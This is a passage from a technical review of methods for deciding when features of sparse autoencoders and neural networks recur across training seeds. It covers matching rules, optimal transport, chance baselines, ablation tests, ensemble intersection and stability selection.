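In practice the choice of rule may matter less than these examples suggest. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) used best match on SAEs trained on GPT-2, partly because it takes much less computation. They then repeated the matching with one-to-one assignment. The two sets of matched features had a Jaccard index (the size of their overlap divided by the size of their union) of 0.978. But a high index doesn't guarantee that the two rules chose the same partners. In the worked table, both rules match the same two A features, so the index is 1, but they give A1 different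 partners.

A feature's best match is especially uncertain when another candidate is almost as close. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) proves that the estimated best match is correct if every estimated distance is within ε of its true value and the true best match is closer than the runner-up by more than 2ε. The same holds for similarities. A1 is only 0.05 more similar to B1 than to B2, so errors of 0.03 could reverse the choice.

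### Optimal transport

One-to-one assignment must leave some features unmatched when one run has more features than the other. Best match avoids this but favours large networks, because a large enough network can contain a match for every feature of a smaller one. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) shows this with two networks, X and Y, of three neurons each. The responses of X are uncorrelated with those of Y. A third network, Z, has six neurons, one counterpart for each neuron in X and Y. The average best-match correlation is 0 from X to Y, but 1 from X to Z and 1 from Y to Z.

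Their alternative, soft matching, comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material between places at the lowest cost. Each of the *N*ₓ neurons in X is like a warehouse with 1/*N*ₓ units of material to send, and each of the *N*ᵧ neurons in Y must receive 1/*N*ᵧ. A sender may divide its material among several receivers. If *P*ᵢⱼ is the amount that goes from neuron *i* to neuron *j*, the similarity score is

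$$s(X,Y)=\max_{P}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,r_{ij}\qquad\text{with}\quad P_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j P_{ij}=\frac{1}{N_x},\quad \sum_i P_{ij}=\frac{1}{N_y}$$

In the example, half of Z's capacity belongs to neurons that correlate with nothing in X, so the score between X and Z is 0.5 instead of 1. The score is also the same in both directions. When the networks have the same number of neurons, soft matching reduces to one-to-one assignment, as *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) also notes. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) extends the method to networks of different depths by matching layers and neurons at the same time.

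Soft matching must distribute each neuron's full weight across neurons in the other network, so even a neuron with no real counterpart is matched to the closest ones available. Identifying which features recur therefore still requires a similarity threshold for individual pairs.

Cao and colleagues use optimal transport differently, to measure the distance between two individual features. They represent each feature by the tokens that activate it most strongly, weighted by the strength of activation. The distance between two features is the smallest average distance the weight must move to turn one set of tokens into the other, where two tokens are farther apart if the model represents them more differently. Two features can therefore be close even if they activate on different tokens, as long as the tokens are alike, whereas correlation would find no similarity. They tested it on SAEs from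 different layers of one model, not on SAEs or models with different seeds.

### Thresholds and the level expected by chance

Many SAE papers count two directions as a match if their cosine is at least 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of at most about 46 degrees. This criterion is loose enough that a feature in run A can match one in run B, which matches one in run C, even though the features in A and C are nearly orthogonal. This can happen because two directions on opposite sides of a third, each at 46 degrees to it, are slightly more than a right angle apart.

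Gerasimov and colleagues varied the matching threshold for several types of SAE. For every type, a higher threshold reduced the share of features that recurred in nearly every run, but the ranking of the types stayed the same. Comparisons between types may therefore be more reliable than any single percentage.

A threshold should at least be well above what chance would produce. Take one fixed direction and one random direction in *d* dimensions. The squared cosines between the random direction and *d* perpendicular axes add up to 1, and no axis is special, so the average squared cosine with any fixed direction is 1/*d*. The cosine itself averages zero, which makes its standard deviation 1/√*d*. When *d* is large its distribution is close to normal, so the probability that it exceeds *t* is roughly *e*^(−*dt*²/2). Among *F* random directions, the expected number above *t* is *F* times as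 large. The best cosine will be near the value of *t* at which this expected number falls to 1:

$$F\,e^{-dt^2/2}=1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad t\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\ln F}{d}}$$

The formula gives about 0.16 for a dictionary of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 Small. This approximation is slightly too high, and the typical value is closer to 0.14. Either way, 0.7 is far above chance. The margin is much smaller in narrow layers, since the formula gives 0.55 for a dictionary of the same size in 64 dimensions.

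The cosine of a feature's best match should be compared with the best cosine expected from random directions, not the average. Jedryszek and Crook give the average absolute cosine between two random directions in *d* dimensions as √(2/(π*d*)), which is 0.035 when *d* is 512. But the best match for a feature among 16,384 random directions in that space has a cosine of about 0.19. Two dictionaries with nothing in common could therefore have best matches that average 0.19, and would look more than five times as similar as chance if compared with 0.035.

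Even the correct random baseline may be too easy to beat. A layer's activations vary much more along some directions than others, so two SAEs could have similar directions because both learned only this overall shape. Stronger controls use SAEs trained on artificial data with the same overall shape, or on the activations of a model with random weights.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares every stability score with the score of random dictionaries on the same measure. When compute limits training, reconstruction can seem to have converged while the similarity between decoders is still within 1.5 per cent of the random value. A low reconstruction error is therefore not evidence that an SAE's features would recur.

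### Four meanings of "the same feature"

A high score, even one far above chance, doesn't show which properties two features share. They might have the same direction, be active on the same inputs, have the same causal effect on the rest of the network, or fit the same human description. These properties often occur together, but none of them guarantees the others.

Two features with the same direction can be active on different inputs, because the encoder determines when each is active. Features can also be active on the same inputs despite having different directions. For example, if all the French text in a sample were recipes, a feature for French and a feature for cooking might be active on nearly the same tokens. More varied text would separate them. The fur and dog-body detectors that Olah and colleagues described pose the same problem in vision networks.

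To test for the same causal effect, a researcher changes each feature in turn and compares what happens later in the network. This test is the most relevant one for editing a model. But an effect on one set of inputs may not carry over to others, and the result depends on the kind of change, such as removing a feature or strengthening it.

Descriptions are the easiest criterion for matching features and probably the weakest. A language model can describe the text that activates each feature and judge whether two descriptions agree, but a broad description fits many features. In an example from Cao and colleagues, several features are active on simple addition problems. One may be active only when the first number is 5, while others respond to different properties of the numbers, but "addition" would describe them all.

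Matched features can also have more similar descriptions without being better substitutes for each other. Cao and colleagues matched features between layers 12 and 13 of the language model Gemma-2-2B. A language model classified 58.6 per cent of their matches as similar, compared with 20.4 per cent for matches based on decoder cosine. They then replaced the features in one layer's reconstruction with their matches from the other layer and measured how well the model predicted text. The loss was almost the same for both methods, at 2.74784 for theirs and 2.74774 for decoder cosine, where lower is better. The replacement test may have been too insensitive to show a difference.

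Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Automatic descriptions of the SAEs' features could still predict well when the features were active, but few of these features recurred across dictionary seeds. SAEs on the trained GPT-2 had a large group of features that did recur, over a wide range of thresholds. A convincing description is therefore not evidence that another run would contain the same feature.

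The criteria also disagree when one run splits a feature into several. Suppose SAE A has a feature for dogs that is on for 200 inputs, and SAE B has two features with the same direction, one on for 100 of those inputs and the other for the other 100. The cosine between the dog feature and either half is 1. Their correlation is about 0.71, just enough to pass a threshold of 0.7, but a split into three equal parts would lower it to 0.58. Removing one half changes the activations on only 100 of the 200 inputs, so it has only part of the effect of removing the dog feature. Removing both halves would reproduce the full effect. One-to-one assignment can pair the dog feature with only one half, so the other may appear to be new.

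### Removing a feature and its match

Karl Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether features that match in direction also have the same causal effect. He used two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which divide an image into patches and produce a vector, or token, for each. He kept the encoders fixed and changed only the dictionary seed.

In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs on 4,000 COCO photographs. He sampled 128 features from each SAE and matched each feature to a partner in every other SAE, using one-to-one assignment on the cosine similarity between decoder vectors. This gave 640 features with four partners each, or 2,560 matched pairs per setting.

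For each pair, he subtracted the first feature's contribution from every token at the chosen layer, ran the encoder's later layers, and recorded the change in the output. He then did the same with its partner. If δ is the change from removing the first feature and δ′ the change from removing its match, the output error is

$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\|\delta'-\delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2}$$

with both sums taken over the same 500 held-out images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. This means that the difference between the two changes is no more than half the size of the first. For example, a match whose removal has exactly the same kind of effect at half the strength just passes. The test isn't symmetric, because starting from the weaker feature would give an error of 1, and the same pair would fail.

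| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, smaller SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in each SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Average features active per token | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Matched pairs that passed, of 2,560 | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Strong matches that failed | 208 of 512 | 281 of 1,338 | 226 of 2,016 |
| Passes with random decoder directions, of 3,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
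| Passes with SAEs trained on artificial tokens, of 2,560 | not tested | 0 | 1 |
| Passes after shuffling the matches, of 1,536 (post hoc) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong predictions by the cosine rule, of 2,560 | 57 | 66 | 86 |
| Wrong predictions by the layer rule, of 2,560 (post hoc) | 34 | 23 | 34 |

A strong match has decoder and encoder cosines both above 0.7. No weaker match passed in these three settings, but two in five strong matches failed at DINOv2 layer 6. The settings differ in several ways, including the layer, the encoder and the number of active features, so comparing them can't show why the pass rate varies so much. The SAEs at DINOv2 layer 6 had by far the most active features and the fewest strong matches, which may be part of the reason.

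The controls make it unlikely that pairs passed by chance. One control used SAEs trained on Gaussian noise with the same variances and correlations between coordinates as the real tokens. Another replaced the second SAE with one whose decoder directions stayed random during training. These random-direction SAEs also reconstructed the layer worse and had many more active features, so they differ from the ordinary SAEs in more than their directions. A third control avoided this problem by keeping the trained SAEs and giving each sampled feature another feature's partner, and none of these shuffled pairs passed.

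Li also checked the test on altered copies of each SAE. When Li reordered the features and rescaled their weights without changing their contributions, all 640 pairs passed. When Li instead reassigned the encoder directions among the features and kept every decoder direction, none passed. Every pair in this second check had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, so features with the same decoder direction can have different effects.

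#### Why strong matches fail

Running the later layers for every removal is slow, so Li looked for faster ways to predict the result. The cosine rule predicts a pass if the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine is at least 0.71. He chose these thresholds on a separate setting before measuring the three settings in the table. Most of the rule's mistakes were pairs that it predicted would fail but that passed.

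The layer rule compares what the two features add at the layer where the edit takes place, without running any later layers. Its error is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

where *c* is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the features' lists of activations, and *r* is the overall size of the match's activations relative to the first feature's. The rule predicts a pass if this error is at most 0.25. All three quantities have to be near 1 for the error to be small.

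The formula helps explain why so many strong matches fail. Even if the activations are perfectly proportional, so that ρ = 1, the lowest possible error for a given cosine is 1 − *c*². At the conventional threshold of 0.7, this is 0.51, about twice the bound. A pair needs a cosine of at least about 0.87 to satisfy the layer rule. Two features with a cosine of 0.7 may still count as related, but removing one is unlikely to have nearly the same effect as removing the other.

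Feature splitting explains few of the failures. Li replaced each single match with a combination of up to eight features from the second SAE, which raised the number of passes by at most five per setting. A weighted sum of all the second SAE's features did slightly better, with 345, 1,104 and 1,852 passes. If most failed features had split into a few parts, as in the dog example, these replacements should have recovered many more.

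At DINOv2 layer 6, the layer rule added about 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with 1.08 seconds for running the later layers. The rule cannot fully replace the output test. Li took eight pairs on which the rule and the output test had consistently disagreed and tested them on 250 new images. For one pair, they still disagreed by more than the choice of images could explain. Its layer error was 0.178, a clear pass, but its output error was 0.451. The two features added similar vectors, and the later layers amplified the small difference between them.

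#### Planned and post hoc results

Li fixed the bound of 0.25, the cosine rule, the random-direction and artificial-token controls, and three comparisons before measuring the main settings. He added the layer rule and the shuffled matches after seeing the results of the comparisons, so they deserve more caution. The layer rule's advantage held on 500 new images and on a second sample of features, but those checks were also post hoc.

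The planned comparison between matched pairs and controls succeeded in every setting. A second planned comparison tested whether the output test's results on two halves of the images agreed with each other more than the cosine rule agreed with the output test, by a required margin. This succeeded in only one setting, by a single pair, and failed in all three on the fresh images. The cosine rule therefore predicts the output test's result nearly as well as repeating the test on other images does.

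The pass rate depends on the choice of 0.25 as the bound. In a post hoc check, tightening the bound to 0.1 lowered the pass rate at DINOv2 layer 6 from 12 to 7.5 per cent, and loosening it to 0.5 raised it to 16 per cent. For the smaller SAEs at layer 11, the pass rate was 61 per cent at 0.1 and 75 per cent at 0.5. The ranking of the settings by pass rate did not change.

The remaining planned comparison was meant to test whether features that pass also keep the same name in the other SAE. Li named a feature after an object category if that category's outlines in the photographs covered at least half of the feature's activation. More than nine in ten features had no name, which left too few named features for the comparison. Among pairs in which both features had a name, the names agreed for all 201 pairs that passed and for 29 of the 30 that failed. The sample is small and many of these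 pairs share a feature, but it gives no sign that matching names can identify features with matching effects.

Of the 640 features in each of the three settings, 50, 211 and 368 respectively passed with their partners in all four other SAEs. If each pair passed independently with the same probability, the expected numbers would be fewer than 1, about 19 and about 153. Passes are therefore concentrated in particular features that recur across SAEs, while other features fail repeatedly.

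## Intersecting matches across an ensemble

Li counted the features that passed with their partners in all four other SAEs. This is a strict intersection, because one failure excludes a feature. Anyone matching one run against several others has to decide how many matches a feature needs, and that choice can greatly change how many features remain.

If *X*ᵢ of the *n* other runs contain a match for feature *i* of the chosen run, the anchor, its reappearance rate is

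$$\hat p_i=\frac{X_i}{n}$$

The strict intersection contains the features with *X*ᵢ = *n*. A *k*-of-*n* rule keeps every feature with *X*ᵢ ≥ *k*. Both rules lose information by reducing a rate to a yes or a no, but some purposes need a definite list of features.

### How many runs are enough

The measured rate estimates *p*ᵢ, the probability that another run of the same recipe would contain a match. If the runs are independent, *X*ᵢ follows a binomial distribution, and the estimate's standard error is √(*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)/*n*). For a feature with a true rate of 0.75, the standard error is 0.22 with four other runs and 0.04 with 95.

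This formula doesn't work for features that recur in every run, because a measured rate of 1 gives an error of zero. A better guide is the lowest true rate that would still produce *n* matches in *n* runs at least 5 per cent of the time, which is 0.05^(1/*n*). This rate is 0.47 for four other runs, 0.86 for 20 and 0.97 for 95. So even if a feature recurs in all four other runs, about half of all runs might still lack it.

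Adding runs makes survival more informative, but it also removes features that nearly always reappear. A feature with a 0.9 chance of reappearing in each run reappears in all of four other runs with probability 0.9⁴, or 0.66, and in all of 20 with probability 0.12. The strict intersection can only shrink as runs are added, so its size in an ensemble of five is a poor guide to its size in an ensemble of 20.

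Requiring a feature to match in several runs filters out false matches. Suppose none of the 16,384 features in a dictionary has a real counterpart in the other runs, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false match in any one run. Comparing the dictionary with one run then gives about 819 false matches. With four runs, only about 0.1 features are expected to match falsely in all four, if the errors are independent.

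| Matches required | Chance of keeping a feature with a true rate of 0.9 | Expected false survivors among 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.90 | 819 |
| 4 of 4 | 0.66 | 0.1 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.95 | 8 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| 20 of 20 | 0.12 | practically none |
| 15 of 20 | 0.99 | practically none |

With four or five other runs, a lenient rule keeps many more real features but also lets through a few false ones. This trade-off nearly disappears with 20 runs, because requiring 15 matches keeps nearly all the real features that requiring 20 would lose and still lets almost nothing through by chance.

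### Errors that every run shares

The last column of the table is valid only if a false match in one run doesn't make a false match in the next more likely. Drawing the seeds independently does not guarantee this, because some features may be more prone to false matches than others. Suppose 1 per cent of the features find a false match in every run, for a reason common to all the runs, and the rest do so 4 per cent of the time. The overall rate in a single comparison is still about 5 per cent, but about 164 false matches now survive four comparisons, and further comparisons would not remove them.

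A feature may match across every seed because of errors in the shared training data. The shared architecture may also make a few coordinates much larger than the rest, which would give every dictionary similar directions regardless of what the model had learned. The anchor's feature is also the same in every comparison, so if it lies where many directions are close together, it will have a close match each time. Adding seeds does not help with any of these problems, but a control model with random weights can reveal the effects of the architecture.

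### Intersection and voting in statistics

Statisticians faced the same choice between intersection and voting when working out which of many variables affect an outcome. They often use the Lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises the total size of the coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. It selects the variables with nonzero coefficients.

Bach (2008), in *Bolasso*, used a strict intersection. He proved that if the penalty shrinks at a certain rate as the data grow, the Lasso selects every relevant variable with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast. It also selects irrelevant variables, but which ones it selects varies at random. Intersecting the selections from many datasets would therefore leave only the relevant variables. Since researchers usually have one dataset, Bach imitated many by the bootstrap, which draws observations from the original data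 with replacement. With *N* observations and *m* bootstrap copies, the probability of ending with the wrong set is at most

$$m A_1 e^{-A_2 N}+A_3\frac{\log N}{\sqrt N}+A_4\frac{\log m}{m}$$

where the *A*s are positive constants. The first term grows with *m*, because every extra copy is another chance to lose a relevant variable. The last term shrinks for large *m*, because extra copies remove irrelevant ones. In a simulation with 16 variables, of which eight were relevant, Bach chose a case where no penalty made the ordinary Lasso select exactly the right eight. Intersecting 128 copies succeeded over a range of penalties. The proof covers problems with few variables, and Bach (2009), in *Model-Consistent Sparse Estimation through the Bootstrap*, needed a two-step procedure for problems with many.

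Strict intersection works here because the relevant variables hardly ever fail to appear. Where a real feature reappears only nine times in ten, voting is safer. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed a voting rule. They repeatedly draw a random half of the data, select variables from each half, and keep those whose selection frequency reaches a cutoff π. They also proved a limit on the expected number *V* of irrelevant variables that get through:

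$$\mathbb{E}(V)\le\frac{1}{2\pi-1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}$$

Here *p* is the number of candidate variables, *q* is the average number selected from each half, and the cutoff π must be above one half. With 4,088 candidates and 50 selections per half, a cutoff of 0.9 allows an expected 0.8 false selections, and 0.6 allows about 3. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) reports that Meinshausen and Bühlmann recommended a cutoff between 0.6 and 0.9 and claimed that the exact value matters little.

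In "Stability Selection", Meinshausen and Bühlmann illustrated their method with 4,088 gene measurements from 115 samples of a bacterium that makes vitamin B2. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, turning the other 4,082 into noise. A standard Lasso, tuned by cross-validation, selected 14 of the noise genes. When they instead ranked genes by how often the Lasso selected them across random subsamples, the top four were all unshuffled genes. A version that also randomised the penalties ranked all six above every noise gene.

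The bound assumes that the selection method does no worse than random guessing and that the irrelevant variables are exchangeable, which in practice means roughly that each is equally likely to be selected. Like the independent-error calculation above, the second assumption fails because an artefact that turns up in every run is much more likely to be selected than ordinary noise.

In *Variable selection with error control*, Shah and Samworth (2011) split the data into complementary halves and removed both assumptions by instead bounding the expected number of selected variables that the original method would rarely select. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) describes their guarantees as stronger than the original ones when the method has a single tuning value. Applied to neural networks, such a bound could limit how many rarely recurring features are selected by chance, but it would not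 limit artefacts that recur every time.

### Icasso

In regression, a variable keeps its identity from one sample to the next, so it is easy to count how often it is selected. Neurons, dictionary elements and the components found by independent component analysis (ICA) have no fixed labels. ICA separates mixed recordings into the independent signals that might have produced them, but most ICA algorithms give different components each time they run.

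In *Icasso*, Himberg and Hyvärinen ran the algorithm many times and clustered all the resulting components. They measured similarity by the absolute correlation |*r*ᵢⱼ|, because the sign of a component is arbitrary. A component that recurs reliably across runs forms a tight cluster rather than scattered points. Their quality index is the average similarity within a cluster minus the average similarity between its members and everything outside it, so an ideal cluster scores 1.

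Icasso can test two kinds of reliability, separately or together. Rerunning the algorithm from new random starting values tests the algorithm itself, while rerunning it on bootstrapped data tests whether the result depends on the particular sample. These correspond fairly closely to changing a dictionary's seed and changing its training data.

In one test, Himberg and Hyvärinen ran ICA 15 times on a two-minute magnetic recording of a person's brain activity, reduced from 122 channels to 20 dimensions. The most reliable components included eye movements, the heartbeat, muscle activity from biting and the signal of a digital watch. The watch was a real source of the recorded signal, but it had nothing to do with the brain. The fourth most reliable component recurred in repeated experiments and under other settings, but they had no physiological explanation for it. Recurrence helped them find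 stable components, but they needed separate knowledge to work out what those components were.

The user chooses the number of clusters in Icasso. In one run of the test, one index indicated nine clusters and others indicated 12 or 21. Hyvärinen (2011) later released a procedure in *Code for Testing Independent Components* that compares components from several subjects or recording sessions and identifies those that recur more consistently than expected by chance.

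### When matches do not chain

Clustering several runs raises a problem that two runs do not have, because features that match a common neighbour may not match each other. If A in the first run and C in the third each have a cosine of *t* with B in the second, the cosine between A and C can be as low as

$$2t^2-1$$

Matching at the usual threshold of 0.7 is not transitive. If directions A and C each have a cosine of 0.7 with B, their cosine with each other can be as low as −0.02. For example, if B points along (1, 0), A along (1, 1) and C along (1, −1), then A and C each have a cosine of 0.71 with B but 0 with each other. Guaranteeing that A and C also reach 0.7 requires a threshold of about 0.92 for their matches with B. Correlations have the same limit, because a correlation is the cosine between two lists of activations after subtracting each list's mean.

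Whether these three features count as one recurring feature depends on the rule:

| Rule, with a threshold of 0.7 | Result |
|---|---|
| Anchor on A's run | A recurs in one of the two other runs |
| Anchor on B's run | B recurs in both other runs |
| Cluster by single linkage | One feature, present in all three runs |
| Cluster by average or complete linkage | A pair and a leftover feature |
| Require a match between every two runs | No feature is present in all three runs |

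Matching every other run to a single anchor run takes the least computation. Every match is then within 46 degrees of the anchor's feature, although two matches may still be perpendicular to each other. This method misses any feature that the anchor lacks, and the results can change with the anchor, so repeating the count with several anchors is worthwhile.

Clustering treats all the runs equally and can find a feature even if one of the runs lacks it. But the result depends on the rule for merging clusters. Single linkage merges two clusters if any member of one is close enough to any member of the other, so it can link perpendicular features through a chain of intermediate ones. Complete linkage requires every pair of members to be close. Himberg and Hyvärinen chose average linkage, partly because others had reported that single linkage was more sensitive to noise and because complete linkage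 merged clusters inconsistently in their own tests. A cluster can also contain two features from the same run, so a researcher has to count the runs in a cluster as well as its members.

Requiring a match between every two runs is the strictest option and the most direct test of the claim that all the runs contain the same feature. Requiring the matches to be mutual would make it stricter still. But the number of comparisons grows quickly. With 96 runs, matching from one anchor takes 95 comparisons, while matching all pairs takes 4,560. EleutherAI reported that a single one-to-one matching of SAEs with 131,000 elements took eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory. At that speed, 4,560 matchings would take over four years if run one after another. Best match avoids most of this time and memory use.

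### From two groups of features to 96 dictionaries

Li and colleagues had already sorted the neurons of image classifiers by how reliably they recurred. *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* contains an early proposal to do the same for SAE features. The experiment used a small language model and six SAEs, with different random starting weights and 256 to 8,192 elements each. For each feature in a smaller dictionary, it measured the highest cosine with any feature in a larger one. The scores of a 1,024-element dictionary had two peaks, near 0.3 and near 1. The post speculated that the features near 1 were the "real" ones and that the others were dead or reflected noise.

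Two results support the division. Scores below 0.5 had nearly the same distribution as scores between random vectors. A feature's scores against two larger dictionaries also agreed closely, so mostly the same features failed to recur each time. But the dictionaries differed in size as well as seed, and a low-scoring feature might, as the post notes, be meaningful but missing from the larger dictionary. The share of high-scoring features fell from over 90 per cent in the smallest dictionary to under 25 per cent in one with 4,096 elements. Their number rose, however, so a larger dictionary can look less reproducible even when it contains more recurring features.

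Gerasimov and colleagues ran a much larger version of this experiment and measured a reappearance rate for every feature. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of one fixed GPT-2, each with 16,384 elements, of which at most 64 were active on any token. Every SAE was trained on the same billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. The rates therefore measure reappearance across SAE seeds only, and might well have been lower if the data or token order had also changed.

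One SAE served as the anchor and was compared with the other 95 at a cosine threshold of 0.7, and the count was repeated with five choices of anchor. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few features were close to this average. Many recurred in almost every SAE, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. If every feature had the same 75% chance of recurring in each SAE, nearly all of them would recur in between 60 and 83 of the 95.

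Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if its rate is at most 0.05. With 95 comparisons, this means at least 91 matches or at most four. In one of their comparisons, 52 per cent of features were stable and 10 per cent unstable. In another with the same layer and dictionary size, 45 per cent were stable and 8 per cent unstable. That leaves about 38 per cent of features in the first and 47 per cent in the second spread over a wide range of rates in the middle of the distribution, although Gerasimov and colleagues describe the middle as relatively empty.

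A small ensemble would remove nearly all the unstable features, since a feature with a rate of 0.05 has almost no chance of surviving four comparisons. It would be much worse at separating stable features from those with intermediate rates, because a feature with a rate of 0.7 survives four comparisons about a quarter of the time.

#### Removing stable and unstable features

Unstable features were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. Automatic descriptions of unstable features more often mentioned the form of a word, such as the letters "Tor" at its start, while those of stable features more often mentioned phrases and grammatical roles.

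Removing a rare feature affects few tokens, and unstable features are rarer on average, so comparing equal numbers of each would make the stable ones look more important. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues removed either *N* random stable features or 4*N* random unstable ones. Based on average frequencies, the unstable set would be active about 1.6 times as often as the stable set. They repeated the sampling ten times for each *N* and measured how much less accurate the SAE's reconstruction became and how much GPT-2's prediction error rose when that reconstruction replaced the original activations.

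Removing many unstable features had little effect on either measure, while removing far fewer stable features did much more damage. This is good evidence that stable features account for most of what the SAE reconstructs and GPT-2 uses at that layer. The test removed random groups of features and averaged over ordinary text, so it doesn't rule out that some unstable features are important. The stable features' large contribution may also partly explain why they recur, since training rewards accurate reconstruction and so favors learning directions that contribute a lot to it in most runs.

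#### A new dictionary from recurring features

Gerasimov and colleagues then used recurrence to build a better dictionary. They went through the features of several SAEs in order and added each one to a pool unless its cosine similarity with a feature already in it was at least 0.7. They estimated each pooled feature's reappearance rate, initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 highest-rate features, and trained it on about 2 million more tokens. For comparison, they built other SAEs from the lowest-rate features and from a random sample of the pool.

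The SAE made from the most frequent features reconstructed GPT-2's activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. The one made from the least frequent features did worse than an SAE that started from random weights and had the same short training. A modest number of source SAEs was enough to fill most of the new dictionary with high-rate features. On standard tests, the SAE made from the most frequent features scored slightly higher than an ordinary SAE for the quality of automatic descriptions (0.850 against 0.818) and for detecting concepts with a single feature (0.673 against 0.656).

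This new dictionary can include features that are missing from most of the source SAEs, so it is not a strict intersection. In one example, the selected features had rates of about 0.3 or more before the extra training, which then lowered some of those rates further. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions can help reconstruction, which fits their finding that unstable features together occupy a recurring region of activation space. The pool also has the chaining problem. In the earlier example, it keeps A and C and drops B if A comes first, but keeps only B if B comes first.

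### Keeping every feature

If each SAE finds only some of the available features, several together should find more, so *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) keeps the union of their features instead of the intersection. The paper proves that a weighted sum of the reconstructions from several SAEs equals the reconstruction from one large SAE that contains all their features. Eight SAEs with *M* features each therefore form a dictionary of 8*M* features, including duplicates.

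The experiments compared two ways of ensembling SAEs with an expanded SAE, a single SAE with as many features as the whole ensemble. Naive bagging trains the SAEs separately with different seeds and averages their reconstructions. Boosting trains them one after another, each on the error left by the earlier ones, and adds their reconstructions. Each method was repeated five times, and its stability is the average, over features, of the highest cosine similarity between a feature and any feature from the other four repetitions.

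| Model | Measure | Expanded SAE | Naive bagging, 8 SAEs | Boosting, 8 SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | Variance explained | 0.946 | 0.895 | 0.961 |
| | Stability | 0.372 | 0.745 | 0.707 |
| Pythia-160M | Variance explained | 0.987 | 0.929 | 0.998 |
| | Stability | 0.204 | 0.731 | 0.680 |
| Gemma 2-2B | Variance explained | 0.948 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| | Stability | 0.268 | 0.633 | 0.583 |

Boosting gave the best reconstruction for all three models, and both kinds of ensemble were much more stable than the expanded SAE. Part of bagging's gain in stability, however, comes from how the score is calculated. A feature in a bagged ensemble can match one in any of 32 separately trained SAEs, eight in each of the other four ensembles, while a feature of the expanded SAE can match one in only four SAEs. A feature that appears in one SAE in ten has a 97 per cent chance of appearing in at least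 one of 32. The score can therefore rise even if no feature becomes more reproducible from one SAE to the next.

Keeping duplicates also makes it harder to remove a concept. Gadgil and colleagues trained a classifier to guess professions from biographies in which profession and gender were linked, for example with only male professors and female nurses. They removed the 20 features most closely related to gender and measured how much of the bias this corrected, with a score of 1 matching a classifier trained on balanced data. For professors and nurses, the expanded SAE scored 0.047, boosting 0.066 and bagging 0.021. Bagging also scored lowest on the other three pairs of professions. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the bagged dictionary held more than 20 similar gender features, so some remained. Gerasimov and colleagues' pooled dictionary, which leaves out near-duplicates, came much closer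 to an ordinary SAE on a similar test, scoring 0.258 against 0.269.

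## Neurons that recur across seeds

Gerasimov and colleagues' 96 dictionaries all read activations from the same GPT-2, so they don't test whether features recur when the model itself is retrained. Neurons are the simplest units for that test because they need no dictionary, whose own seed would add to the disagreement. Rotating a layer also generally changes what the network computes, so training might settle on the same individual neurons and not only on the same space.

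### Single units and small groups in vision networks

Li and colleagues compared units at the same depth in their four ImageNet classifiers. In a convolutional layer, a unit is a channel, which applies one learned filter at every position in an image. Li and colleagues correlated the units' activations over the ImageNet validation images, then paired units both by best match and by one-to-one assignment.

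In the first layer, the best-match correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. The two pairing rules agreed on most of the strongly correlated units. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often much less correlated. Li and colleagues suggest that two networks may use different numbers of units for the same thing. If one has six filters for faces and the other has five, one-to-one assignment leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated partner.

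To look for such cases, they trained a linear map to predict each unit of one network from the units of the other. A Lasso penalty pushed the map to use as few units as possible.

| Layer | Units | Units with no match above 0.5 | Prediction error, no penalty | Prediction error, penalty 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.172 |
| 2 | 256 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.392 |
| 3 | 384 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.462 |
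| 4 | 384 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.477 |
| 5 | 256 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.436 |

In the first two layers, a penalty that set most of the weights to zero hardly raised the error. At the penalties Li and colleagues chose for closer study, the map predicted each first-layer unit from an average of 4.7 units, with an error of 0.235, and each second-layer unit from an average of 2.5. Many units without a single counterpart therefore seem to correspond to a small group of units. In the deeper layers, the map did badly even without a penalty. In layers 4 and 5, its error was little or no lower than the roughly 0.5 that the heaviest penalty gave in every layer. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the features in the deeper layers were unique to each network or the map had trained poorly.

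They also used spectral clustering, which treats the units of both networks as points in one graph, links them by their correlations, and cuts the graph where the links are weak. One resulting group contained four units from the first network and three from the second, all of which responded to green objects. So although some features recurred as single units, others recurred only as a small subspace that each network divided up differently.

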